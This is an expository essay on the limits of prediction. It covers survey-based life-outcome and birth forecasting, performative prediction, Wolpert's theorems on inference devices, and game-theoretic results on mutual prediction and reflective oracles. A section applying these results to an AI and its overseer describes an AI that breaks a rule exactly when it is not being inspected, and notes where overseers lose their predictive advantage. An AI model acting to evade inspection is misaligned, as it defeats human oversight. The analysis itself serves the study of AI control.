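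To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023). For many of these families' children, the winning model's predictions had been far off. It had predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy they call Charles, who reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved his schoolwork from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games until his mother found out. Lola reported 3.75 when the model predicted 3.04. She had help from her grandparents and an elderly neighbor that the survey had not recorded. Hennessey reported 1.25 when the model predicted 2.71. At age 9 she had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest answer available, but the two were physically fighting.

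Such explanations are easy to find afterwards, and 40 families cannot show how common each kind is. Still, the interviews did not reveal any short list of extra questions that would have helped much. Lundberg and colleagues connect the cases to a standard formula:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

Here X is the data about a person, Y is the outcome and f(X) is the prediction. The left side is the average squared error. The first term on the right measures how much outcomes vary among people with the same X. Lundberg and colleagues call it irreducible error, because no algorithm can remove it without different data. The second term, learning error, measures how far the predictions are from the true average outcome for people with the same X.

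Collecting data on more people reduces only the learning error. Asking more questions about each person reduces the irreducible error but can increase the learning error, because the model has to learn how each extra answer relates to the outcome. The Fragile Families Challenge provided 12,942 facts about each child but only 2,121 children to learn from.

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested how general the result is. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes were mostly ones that change slowly or steadily, such as whether the child's parents were married (0.63),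 height (0.62) and household income (0.53). For the median outcome, the models improved R² by only 0.01 over a regression on a single fact. The study did not test newer methods such as language models, which may do better.

The other study had far more data. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams could use government registers covering about six million people. Their best model reached an F1 score of 0.59. It identified 64 percent of the people who had a child, but 45 percent of those it predicted would have one did not.

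The best survey model scored 0.76, though it learned from fewer than a thousand people with known outcomes. The survey sample had a larger share of births, which raises the score. Adjusted for this, the model scored 0.63, still no worse than the register model. Its main advantage was that the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. A simple model that used only this information scored 0.64 before the adjustment.

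Sivak and colleagues also estimated the best score a model could reach. They simulated a population in which everyone's intentions are known and never change, and only conception, pregnancy loss and failed contraception are left to chance. A model with all other information about these people would score between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and on how many births result from failed contraception. The real models score well below that, so reproductive chance explains only part of their error. The estimate is rough. Better biological data might raise it by predicting some of what the simulation leaves to chance, but including other chance events, such as meeting a partner or losing a job, could lower it.

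### What better models could remove

A better algorithm working on the same data can reduce only the learning error. In the Dutch challenge, little learning error seems to have remained. Very different methods reached similar scores, combining them did not help, and the five best register models all missed the same 21 percent of the people who had a child. Adding data on more than about 100,000 people helped little. But the teams finished in October 2024, and current models may extract more from the same records.

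Missing information offers more room for improvement. The interviews raised the accuracy of the survey simulations by nine percentage points, and adding the register model's predictions to the Dutch survey model raised its F1 score from 0.63 to 0.68. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) stresses that error is "irreducible" only relative to the information someone has. Nobody could have learned about Charles's basement from a survey that stopped when he was 9, but his school's login records might have revealed it within days. A system that could read people's messages, purchases and locations would have a large advantage over any of these researchers, so poor results with surveys are weak evidence about what it could do.

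Noise in the behavior itself is harder to remove. If a person's answer depends on a passing mood, a predictor must know the mood to do better than guessing her usual answer. Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by predicting averages. Cantrell and colleagues found a median R² of 0.06 for scales that combine several questions and 0.02 for other outcomes.

Chance events especially limit long-range forecasts. Bella, one of the girls interviewed, was doing well until her father died, which happened after the survey had collected its last data for the predictions. A forecaster who learned of the death could revise the prediction, but one working six years ahead could at best estimate the odds of it. More intelligence would help only if the event had causes that someone could have observed.

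Patterns also change over time, so a model that learned from one generation of teenagers may fail on the next. Cantrell and colleagues trained and tested their models on children of the same age in the same years, so they expect models in real use could do worse. New data can correct for this, but only after a delay.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

None of the errors described so far come from people reacting to forecasts, because the researchers compared their predictions with the behavior of people who hadn't heard them. In real use, a forecast often affects what it predicts. Computer scientists call this performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a loop in which developers train a model, people react to its release, and their reactions change the data. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives traffic forecasts as an example.

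Retraining a model, the usual remedy for changing data, does not always work when people react to the model's predictions. Suppose a navigation app forecasts a delay of p minutes on a bridge, some drivers stay away, and the actual delay is 40 − p/2. Each week the app uses last week's delay as its new forecast. Starting from 40, the forecasts are 20, 30, 25, 27.5 and so on, and they settle at about 26.7, where the forecast matches the delay. If drivers react twice as strongly, the delay is 40 − p. A first forecast of 10 minutes then leads to a delay of 30, a forecast of 30 leads to a delay of 10, and the forecasts alternate forever. A forecast of 20 would be right every week, but this way of retraining never reaches it.

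People's reactions to a forecast are the only source of error that resembles the theorems, because the subject receives the prediction before acting. A better model can often find a forecast that allows for these reactions, but not when someone is determined to do the opposite of whatever it predicts. To learn the reactions, the model needs data from after the forecast is released. Records from before a traffic app existed, for example, would show how long the delays were, but not how many drivers would stay away because of a forecast.

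## Wolpert's theorem that two devices cannot both predict each other

A navigation app forecasts what drivers will do, while some drivers try to guess which route the app will recommend to everyone else, so each side is both a predictor and a subject. David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) studied such cases and proved that two predictors cannot both be guaranteed to predict each other, provided that each can face any question regardless of what the other faces. His *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) restated the theory more simply and extended it.

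The theorem holds whatever the laws of physics are and however much computing power the devices have. But it is narrow, since it allows either device, though not both, to predict the other perfectly, and allows both to be right nearly all the time.

### Histories, setups and answers

Wolpert starts with a set U of possible histories. Each history u describes everything that happens in one possible universe, from beginning to end. To ask whether a computer can forecast clouds, we might let U contain every physically possible history in which the computer receives a question about the sky at noon. Each history includes the computer, the question it gets and the answer it gives.

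An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives the device's starting state in each history, including its program, its data and its question. The conclusion function Y gives its answer, 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no", and each answer must occur in at least one history. A third function, Γ, gives what the device has to find out, such as the state of the sky at noon.

Since the device can only answer yes or no, Wolpert splits Γ into yes-or-no questions, which he calls probes. "Is the sky clear?" is one probe, and "is the sky cloudy?" is another. The probe δ_γ equals 1 if Γ has the value γ and −1 if it doesn't. A device infers Γ if, for every value γ, it has a setup x that guarantees the right answer:

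Y(u) = δ_γ(Γ(u)) for every history u in which X(u) = x

Wolpert calls this weak inference. His smallest example has three histories.

| History | Setup X | Answer Y | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 (yes) | 1 |
| b | 2 | −1 (no) | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 (no) | 2 |

To find out whether Γ is 1, someone gives the device setup 1, which leaves histories a and c possible. In a, the device answers "yes" and Γ is 1. In c, it answers "no" and Γ is 2. Both answers are correct. To find out whether Γ is 2, someone uses setup 2, which leaves only b possible. There the device answers "no" and Γ is 1, which is also correct. The device therefore infers Γ.

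The example also shows how little weak inference requires. With setup 2 the device can only answer "no", and choosing that setup guarantees that "no" is correct. Wolpert accepts this, and counts a device as inferring something even if it is right by accident, doesn't know which question it is answering, or answers after the event. It can infer the color of the sky by only ever naming colors that the sky is not. A device that fails this test would also fail any stricter one, which makes the impossibility theorems very general. But because the test is so easy, passing it is poor evidence of skill. In the 2017 paper, Wolpert defines a stricter notion, physical knowledge, which also requires the device to be able to answer "yes" correctly, and the same limits apply to it.

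### A question about one's own answer

The first theorem is that no device can infer its own answer. Suppose someone asks a device, "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers "yes", it is wrong because its answer was not "no", and if it answers "no", it is wrong because its answer was "no". If Y is the device's answer, coded as 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", the right answer is always −Y, which never equals Y.

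Asking a computer to predict its own answer may seem rigged, so Wolpert turns the question into one about the outside world. Suppose the universe is deterministic and different states always lead to different later states. Let V′ be the set of noon states that follow from the 11 o'clock states in which the computer's display shows "yes". At 10 o'clock, someone asks the computer, "Will the universe be outside V′ at noon?", and it displays its answer at 11. The universe will be in V′ at noon exactly if that answer is "yes", so either answer is wrong.

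More computing time does not help, and neither does storing the right answer in the computer's memory beforehand. The right answer is the opposite of what the display finally shows, so a stored "no" is correct only if the computer ignores it and shows "yes". Using a team of Laplace's demons, the all-calculating intellects named after Laplace, with an "overseer demon" to choose among them does not solve the problem either. The team and its overseer count as one device, and there is a question that device cannot answer correctly.

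The proof uses only the definition of a device, so it holds even in a finite universe without chaos or quantum effects, and even for machines that can solve the halting problem or send signals faster than light. The definition does not involve time, so the theorem also rules out an infallible general-purpose camera or archive. Most arguments against Laplace's demon are less general. The blog post *Laplace's Demon* (2014) discusses a one-page argument by Josef Rukavicka, which relies on a contrarian who hears the forecast and defies it. The post objects that the forecast might arrive too late, and that the argument assumes people are free to defy it. Wolpert's proof avoids both objections because it sets no deadline and does not require anyone to hear the answer.

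In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that this kind of limit on a predictor inside the universe "always seemed pretty obvious to me" and doubts that Laplace would have disagreed, though he grants that spelling out the assumptions is often useful. Wolpert himself calls some of the proofs "almost trivial" and says that they are interesting for what they imply about knowledge. One implication, according to the physicist Philippe Binder, is that physicists can hope for at most a "theory of almost everything".

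A reader who commented on *Laplace's Demon* raised a better objection, that few people would complain about a demon that predicted the stock market perfectly and failed only on paradoxical questions. Wolpert's first theorem is compatible with such a demon. He proves that for any variable with at least three possible values, some device infers it, and he concedes that the limits are often irrelevant to what people want to know. A theorem that ruled out predicting the stock market would need other premises. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) discusses whether such a theorem could follow from a proof that the laws of nature, the data or the computation cannot be simplified, and leaves the question open.

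### Bob and Alice

The second theorem concerns two devices, which Wolpert calls Bob and Alice. They are distinguishable if every combination of their setups can occur in some history. Wolpert compares this to free will, in the limited sense that neither device's setup restricts the other's.

Suppose that Bob gets the question "Will Alice answer yes?" and Alice gets the question "Will Bob answer no?" There are four possible outcomes.

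| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Bob is | Alice is |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | right | wrong |

Bob is right if their answers agree, and Alice is right if they differ, so exactly one is right every time. The proof formalizes this idea. If Bob can infer Alice, he has a setup that guarantees Y_Bob = Y_Alice. If Alice can infer Bob, she has a setup that guarantees Y_Alice = −Y_Bob. Since they are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history Y_Bob = −Y_Bob, which is impossible, so two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other.

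The problem arises only when Bob and Alice get different questions. If both are asked "Will the other answer yes?", both are right whenever their answers agree, and if both are asked "Will the other answer no?", both are right whenever their answers differ. So if their questions always match, they can infer each other perfectly. The theorem doesn't apply in that case because they are no longer distinguishable.

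The theorem also allows one device to infer the other. Wolpert illustrates this with a grid that has a purple and a yellow particle at each location, each with its spin up or down. The purple device's setup is the row, and its answer is the purple particle's spin, with "up" meaning "yes". The yellow device's setup is the column, and its answer is the yellow particle's spin. Here is a small grid of this kind:

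| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | purple up, yellow up | purple down, yellow down |
| Row 2 | purple down, yellow up | purple up, yellow down |

In row 1 the two spins always match, so the purple spin correctly answers "Is yellow up?" In row 2 they are always opposite, so the purple spin correctly answers "Is yellow down?" The purple device therefore infers the yellow one. For the yellow device to infer the purple one, the spins would have to match all the way down some column. But every column crosses row 1, where they match, and row 2, where they don't, and enlarging the grid would not change that.

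A device can predict another without being a better machine. Wolpert gives an example of two distinguishable devices in which one infers the other even though they are copies, in the sense that the same combinations of setup and answer can occur for both.

Three devices can each infer the next in a circle. For example, Bob could have to predict Alice, Alice to predict Carol, and Carol to predict Bob. Each is asked either whether the next will answer "yes" or whether the next will answer "no", and the number of "no" questions is always even. Any two of them can get any combination of questions, but those two questions determine the third. If Bob gets a "yes" question and Alice and Carol get "no" questions, all three are right when Bob and Alice answer "yes" and Carol answers "no". Wolpert proves that such a circle is impossible if the three devices can have any combination of setups.

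### Emulation and control

Knowing Alice's answer is less than knowing what she would answer from any starting point. Turing's universal machine has the greater ability with respect to other machines, and Wolpert calls the equivalent for devices strong inference. The device (X₁, Y₁) strongly infers (X₂, Y₂) if, for every setup x₂ of the second device and every probe δ of its answer, the first device has a setup x₁ such that

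X₁(u) = x₁ implies X₂(u) = x₂ and Y₁(u) = δ(Y₂(u))

Under this definition, the first device can put the second into any state and answer correctly about the result. An ordinary emulator that only reads another program's input also fits the definition if we count that input as part of the emulator's own setup.

No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if their setups depend on each other. If they could, then for any setup *a* of the first device, the second would have a setup *b* that puts the first into *a* and makes their answers differ. The first device would also have a setup that puts the second into *b* and makes their answers agree. In a history with that setup, the second device is in *b*, so their answers would both agree and differ, which is impossible.

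If one device strongly infers another, it can infer everything the other infers, such as the weather, and emulate every device the other emulates. Wolpert calls a device universal if it strongly infers every other device and infers every other variable under consideration. At most one device can be universal, a result that he jokingly calls, together with the second theorem, a "monotheism theorem". Even the universal device might be unable to answer questions about all the other devices' answers at once. It would also need infinitely many setups, because Wolpert counts a computer a minute later as a copy of the same computer, and a device with finitely many setups cannot strongly infer its own copy, so no finite AI system could be universal.

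The same limits apply to control. Someone who flips an unmarked switch in the basement may turn a lamp upstairs on or off without knowing which. Wolpert calls this semi-control. A device has full control of the lamp if, for any yes-or-no question about the lamp, it can force either answer and also give that answer as its conclusion. Anything that controls a variable in this sense also infers it, so the earlier theorems imply that no device controls its own answer and no two distinguishable devices control each other's answers. If two devices can each force the other into any setup, their setups are the same thing under different labels.

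### What changes when a device only has to be usually right

These theorems are about guarantees. Wolpert also studied what happens when histories have probabilities and a device may sometimes be wrong. For each question, he takes the setup that works best and subtracts the device's chance of being wrong from its chance of being right. The accuracy is the average over all the questions:

accuracy = (1/n) Σ max E[Y · δ_γ(Γ) | X = x]

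The sum runs over the n possible values γ of Γ, the maximum is over setups x, and E is the average over histories with that setup. The product Y · δ_γ(Γ) is 1 when the device is right and −1 when it is wrong, so a perfect device has accuracy 1 and a coin toss has accuracy 0. A device with accuracy ε is right a fraction (1 + ε)/2 of the time, averaged over the questions. For example, a device with accuracy 1/2 is right 75 percent of the time.

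Wolpert gives an example in which he calls the second theorem "barely true". Bob and Alice each have two setups, which we can read as the questions "Will the other answer yes?" and "Will the other answer no?" The example uses two probabilities, a and b, with a = (1 − 6b)/2. For b = 0.01, a is 0.47, and the histories divide as follows.

| Bob's question | Alice's question | Share of histories | Their answers | Who is right |
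|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes? | yes? | 2a = 94% | agree | both |
| yes? | no? | 2b = 2% | differ | Alice |
| no? | yes? | 2b = 2% | differ | Bob |
| no? | no? | 2b = 2% | differ | both |

Bob faces the "yes" question in 96 percent of the histories. He is right in 94 of those 96 and wrong in 2, so he scores (94 − 2)/96, or about 0.96, on that question. He is always right about the "no" question, so he scores 1 on it. His accuracy is the average of the two scores, a/(a + b), or about 0.98, and Alice's is the same. Each is therefore right about 99 percent of the time, averaged over the two questions, and a smaller b would bring both arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy.

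Bob and Alice are still distinguishable, since every combination of questions can occur, so the theorem still prevents them from both being perfect. But they nearly always face the same question, and the unavoidable errors occur only when their questions differ. One possible history with different questions is enough to rule out a guarantee, but the loss of accuracy depends on how often such histories occur.

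They occur much more often if Bob and Alice each get each question half the time, independently. Their questions are then mixed in half of the histories, and in each of those exactly one of Bob and Alice is right. Both can be right in the other half. Their success rates can therefore add up to at most 150 percent, and their accuracies on Wolpert's scale to at most 1. The product of the accuracies is thus at most 1/4, the same limit that Wolpert proves in a different way.

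Bob and Alice reach this limit if each has an accuracy of 1/2. Each is then always right about one question and no better than a coin toss on the other, so each is right 75 percent of the time overall. If Bob is instead right 90 percent of the time, Alice can be right at most 60 percent of the time, and if Bob is always right, Alice can do no better than a coin toss.

Wolpert presents independence as the condition that restores a strong limit, but his general formula shows that the questions must also be split fairly evenly. Suppose Bob and Alice get their questions independently, but each gets the "yes" question 98 percent of the time. If they agree whenever both get it and differ otherwise, each is 98 percent accurate, about the same as in the example where their questions were linked.

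### An AI and its overseer

Suppose one device is an AI system and the other is the person who oversees it. If each can be set up independently of the other, they cannot both predict each other's answers with certainty. The theorem is consistent with an AI that always predicts an overseer who cannot predict it, and with the reverse. It therefore doesn't show that people are safe from a superhuman predictor, or that they are unable to predict an AI. Either conclusion would require facts about the actual systems, such as their speed and what each can observe.

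Overseers often have an advantage that the theorem's condition leaves out. If engineers choose every input an AI receives, its setup depends on theirs, and the two are no longer distinguishable. Engineers who keep a copy of the system can also test an input on the copy before giving it to the original. This is close to strong inference, apart from any randomness in the system. Engineers lose much of this advantage once the system works on the open internet, where other people decide what it reads.

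Wolpert also has a theorem about checking whether another device's answer is correct, which is different from predicting what the answer will be. He calls a device self-aware if it has an added function that specifies which question it is answering. The term has nothing to do with consciousness. One device corrects another if it has at least one setup in which its verdict always shows whether the other device's answer was right. Wolpert proves that for any device, there is a self-aware device that it cannot correct.

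The proof is another diagonal argument. Suppose the subject must answer a question whose true answer is "no", and it repeats the overseer's verdict on whether the subject's answer is right. If the verdict is "yes", the subject answers "yes" and is wrong; if the verdict is "no", it answers "no" and is right, so the overseer's verdict is wrong in both cases. As with Strachey's program P, the argument works only if the subject's answer depends on the verdict, and a different overseer may still be able to correct the same subject.

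Another of Wolpert's results limits the questions two devices can ask about each other. Suppose an overseer wants to ask, for each yes-or-no question an AI might be considering and each answer it might give, whether that is what the AI is doing now. If the AI can consider 10 questions, there are 20 combinations of question and answer, so the overseer needs at least 20 questions. For the AI to ask the same about her, it would need at least 40, but it has only 10. With finitely many questions each, at least one of them cannot ask everything about the other. If the AI has more questions than the overseer, she is the one who cannot. She can usually do without this ability, because she rarely needs to know exactly which question the AI is considering. She could ask a single question that covers many of them, such as whether the AI is about to delete any file.

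A result about imperfect predictors may be more worrying in practice. If a device is always right about something, anything that strongly infers the device is always right about it too. This no longer holds if the device is only almost always right. Wolpert constructs a predictor with accuracy arbitrarily close to 1, and an emulator that strongly infers it but has an accuracy of 0 on the same subject. The emulator can reproduce the predictor's answers only in rare histories, where the predictor does no better than a coin toss. Similarly, an overseer who tests a copy of a very reliable system in unusual conditions might reproduce its behavior exactly and still learn nothing about how well it works in ordinary use.

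The second theorem matters most when the two sides have opposite aims. Suppose an AI sometimes breaks a rule, and an overseer has time to inspect only some of its work. She wants to inspect exactly when the AI breaks the rule, and the AI wants to break it exactly when she isn't inspecting. She succeeds if their choices match and the AI succeeds otherwise, so the two sides face mixed questions every time.

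## Equally capable players predicting each other in games

An overseer who wants to inspect an AI when, and only when, it breaks a rule is playing a version of a game called matching pennies. Two players choose heads or tails at the same time. The matcher wins if the choices agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Wolpert's theorem shows that two players can't both be guaranteed to predict each other, but his devices don't learn from experience or choose moves based on their forecasts. Economists and computer scientists have studied players who do both.

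### Two programs that run each other

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers two programs that play matching pennies with unlimited computing power, each with a copy of the other's source code. Neither uses randomness, so each will definitely play either heads or tails. Suppose the matcher will play heads. The mismatcher predicts this and plays tails. But the matcher predicts that and plays tails too, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that the matcher will play tails leads to the same kind of contradiction.

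If the programs try to predict each other by running each other's code, they never finish. A runs B's code, which runs A's code, which runs B's code again, and so on. Unlimited computation doesn't help, because the calls would never end. A device that solved the halting problem for ordinary programs wouldn't help either, because the opponent would have one too and would no longer be an ordinary program. The economist Ken Binmore pointed out in 1987 that a universal machine can predict its opponent perfectly, but not while also playing against it.

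Game theorists avoid the contradiction by letting players randomize. If both players toss fair coins, neither can do better by changing strategy. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. Each player can correctly predict that the other will play heads with probability one half, but not which side will come up. The rest of this section uses "predict" in this weaker sense of getting the probabilities right. It is still unclear how players who start out ignorant of each other could reach such an equilibrium.

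### A grain of truth

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who repeat a game forever learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs meet one condition. A strategy in such a game is a rule that gives the probabilities of a player's next move after every possible course of play. Each player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the opponent might be using. The players update these probabilities after every round and always choose what is best according to their current beliefs. The condition is that each prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the opponent's real strategy some positive probability, however small. The players' play then comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

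A tiny probability is enough because evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose the matcher thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the opponent always plays heads, and otherwise expects fair coin tosses. After 10 heads in a row, the two explanations are about equally likely. After 20, the matcher is 99.9 percent sure that the opponent always plays heads.

The condition is hard to meet because each player's real strategy is a best reply to that player's own beliefs. The priors must therefore cover a set of strategies that also contains the best replies to those priors. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set that works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, both players earn 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Each strategy in the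 set cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. Whichever of these strategies a player expects the opponent to use, and with whatever probabilities, the set contains a best reply. This is no longer true if the set also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

No computable forecasting rule can learn to predict the whole set of strategies that a computer could carry out. Nachbar shows this with a diagonal argument in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (drafted in 1996 and published in 1997). For any forecasting rule, there is a strategy that plays heads for certain whenever the rule gives heads a probability of one half or less, and tails for certain otherwise. The rule is then wrong by at least one half in every round. If a computer can carry out the rule, it can also carry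 out this strategy, so the strategy belongs to the set.

A player who could predict every computable opponent would need an uncomputable rule. In matching pennies, a matcher with this ability would also make uncomputable moves. If a computer could work out those moves, a computable mismatcher could do so too and always play the other side, and the matcher's forecasts would never become accurate. So when two players each prepare for every computable opponent, each faces an uncomputable strategy to which it gives no weight. Leike and colleagues note that a Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two players cannot each be more powerful than the other.

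### When open-minded players fail to predict

Nachbar proved that the conflict extends beyond the set of all computable strategies. He assumes a set of "conventional" strategies and requires that players learn to predict any opponent who uses one, and that each player have a best reply that is also conventional. The set must also be neutral, which means roughly that nobody has tailored it to the payoffs or to favor one player or move. For every strategy in the set, the set also contains the version with heads and tails swapped, and for every strategy that randomizes, it contains a non-random one that uses only moves the randomizing strategy might make. For example, the set of all strategies that remember only the last ten rounds is neutral.

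In repeated matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many other games, no beliefs meet both requirements for both players, however patient the players are. If the players are impatient enough, the same is true of every repeated two-player game in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does.

Nachbar illustrates this with a set of three strategies for matching pennies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin toss every round. Players who think all three possible will learn to predict any of them. But the matcher should play heads against "always heads" and tails against "always tails", and no strategy in the set does both. One best reply for the matcher is to copy the opponent's first move in every later round. The mismatcher can likewise keep playing the opposite of the matcher's first move. If both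 do this, they repeat the same pair of moves from round two on, and the same player loses every time. The loser has no reason to change, because the winner has by then played both heads and tails. Only the fair coin, of the three strategies, could produce both, and every move is equally good against a fair coin.

The general proof uses the fact that in matching pennies, any non-random strategy s loses every round to some other strategy s′. A player who could learn to predict s′ would not keep playing s against it. So if s is a best reply to the player's beliefs, a player with those beliefs cannot learn to predict s′. But neutrality ensures that the conventional set contains such an s′. Randomizing doesn't avoid this problem, because if a random strategy is a best reply, so is every non-random strategy it might produce.

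Nachbar stresses that the theorem shows only that players' failure to predict each other cannot be ruled out. Players whose beliefs happen to be in equilibrium from the start would succeed. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalizes the theorem, but Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that the theorem's learning requirement is too strong. Players only need to be able to learn to predict optimal play, not every conventional strategy. Norman shows that this is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games, in which players gain by making matching choices. The obstacle therefore looks less serious for players with shared aims than for opponents.

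### Opponents with unknown tastes

Foster and Young, in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), assume that players don't know exactly what their opponents want, but make no assumptions about priors or learning rules. In their example, A and B play matching pennies once a day for snacks. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, B buys A a milkshake. If only A shows heads, A buys B a Coke, and if only B does, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each snack.

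Suppose A expects B to show tails, and so decides to show tails. If B is a good predictor, she foresees this and shows heads, so A's prediction is wrong. One player's prediction is wrong whenever both are certain to make a particular move, so at least one must randomize for both to predict well. But a perfectly rational player randomizes only if both moves are exactly equally good.

B is almost never exactly indifferent between heads and tails. Suppose she values the chips at 1 and the Coke at 1.1, and loses 1 whenever she has to buy something. If she thinks A will show heads with probability p, showing heads is worth 1 − 2p to her and showing tails is worth 2.1p − 1. These are equal only if p is exactly 20/41, or about 0.488. After ten rounds there are about a million possible records of play, so her learning rule can produce at most about a million different forecasts. If the values she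 places on the chips and the Coke could have been any real numbers in some range, the chance that one of those forecasts makes her exactly indifferent is zero.

This argument covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, for any two-player game that meets these conditions:

- One player's gain is the other's loss, and every equilibrium gives every move some probability.
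- Small random amounts, drawn once from a continuous range, change the payoffs, and each player knows only their own.
- The players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's moves.

If the random amounts are small enough, for almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium. Here, a player learns to predict the other if the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the real ones shrinks to zero.

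*On Controllability of AI* (2020) cites this theorem as one of many limits on controlling AI. It adds that anticipating what people want may be even harder in practice because people are not perfectly rational. That doesn't follow, because the proof depends on perfect rationality. For example, if A tosses a fair coin, B gets an average of 0 from showing heads and 0.05 from showing tails. If B tosses a coin too, she gives up only 0.025 a round, which hardly anyone would notice. If A also ignores such small losses, both can toss coins forever and predict each other's probabilities correctly. Foster and Young also note that an outside observer may find regularities in play that the players cannot use to predict each other, such as overall frequencies of heads and tails that approach those of a Nash equilibrium.

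### An oracle that breaks ties at random

Perfectly rational players can escape the regress if they share an idealized source of answers called a reflective oracle. A player can ask it whether a program M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if M also consults the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues require the following:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers "yes".
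- If the probability is less than p, it always answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

The rule for ties prevents the diagonal argument from producing a contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's own output will be 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Always answering "yes" would be wrong, because the program would always output 0. Always answering "no" would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is a tie, so the oracle may answer at random.

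No announced probability was correct for the contrarian customer, because her choice jumped from one option to the other at one half. The oracle can randomize at exactly such a point, which makes the probabilities in between possible. To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues use a relative of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem that allows such jumps.

In matching pennies, the matcher uses the oracle to find out whether the opponent is more likely to play heads or tails, and plays that side. The mismatcher does the same but plays the opposite side. If either player favors one side, the other has a definite best reply, which makes the first player want to switch. The only consistent result is that both play heads with probability one half. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any such game, players who choose their moves with a reflective oracle are in a Nash equilibrium.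 If a game has several equilibria, different oracles lead to different ones, so players who share an oracle also agree on which one to play.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. A program can keep revising its guesses so that they approach the right values, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. The halting problem is also limit-computable, because a program can guess that another program runs forever and change the guess if that program stops. Leike and colleagues' program builds an oracle in stages. At stage k, it chooses answers to the first k questions on a list, checks them by running the programs involved for k steps, and revises earlier answers if no answers fit.

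Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to construct a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. The set contains every strategy that a program can compute with the oracle, including all ordinary computable strategies. It also contains best replies to beliefs about the whole set, because a player can compute them with the same oracle.

A grain of truth may not be enough if players don't know which game they are in. A player who believes that any departure from a fixed routine will bring zero reward forever will never test that belief. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies, where the mismatcher plays heads forever and the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds, and neither ever learns to do better. Players can avoid this with Thompson sampling. Each player picks one hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts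 on it for a while, and then picks again. This makes them explore enough that, in any computable game, the probability that each is playing close to a best reply approaches 1.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), including Leike and Taylor, found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which players know the game and don't explore at random. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, they prove that such players come to play almost as in a Nash equilibrium if they share a reflective oracle. All the strategies this requires are limit-computable.

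The result is consistent with the impossibility theorems because it doesn't meet their conditions. Nachbar's theorem requires every random strategy to have a non-random counterpart, but the set that Wyeth and colleagues use contains a random strategy without one. Foster and Young's theorem requires payoffs that can be any real number in a range, whereas here the games must be computable. The oracle also influences the players' beliefs enough to make two moves exactly equally good. Wyeth and colleagues concede that the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. They suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. Two hostile systems would have little reason to share an oracle.

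### Players who include themselves in their forecasts

A player who predicts an equal has to consider what the equal predicts about the player. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) therefore describe agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each agent starts with beliefs about every computable universe that could contain it, and gives more weight to simpler ones. Using reflective oracles, the paper proves that these beliefs give some weight to the true universe (a "grain of truth"), so the agents' predictions of themselves and each other become accurate. No ordinary computer could run these agents exactly, because they need the oracle.

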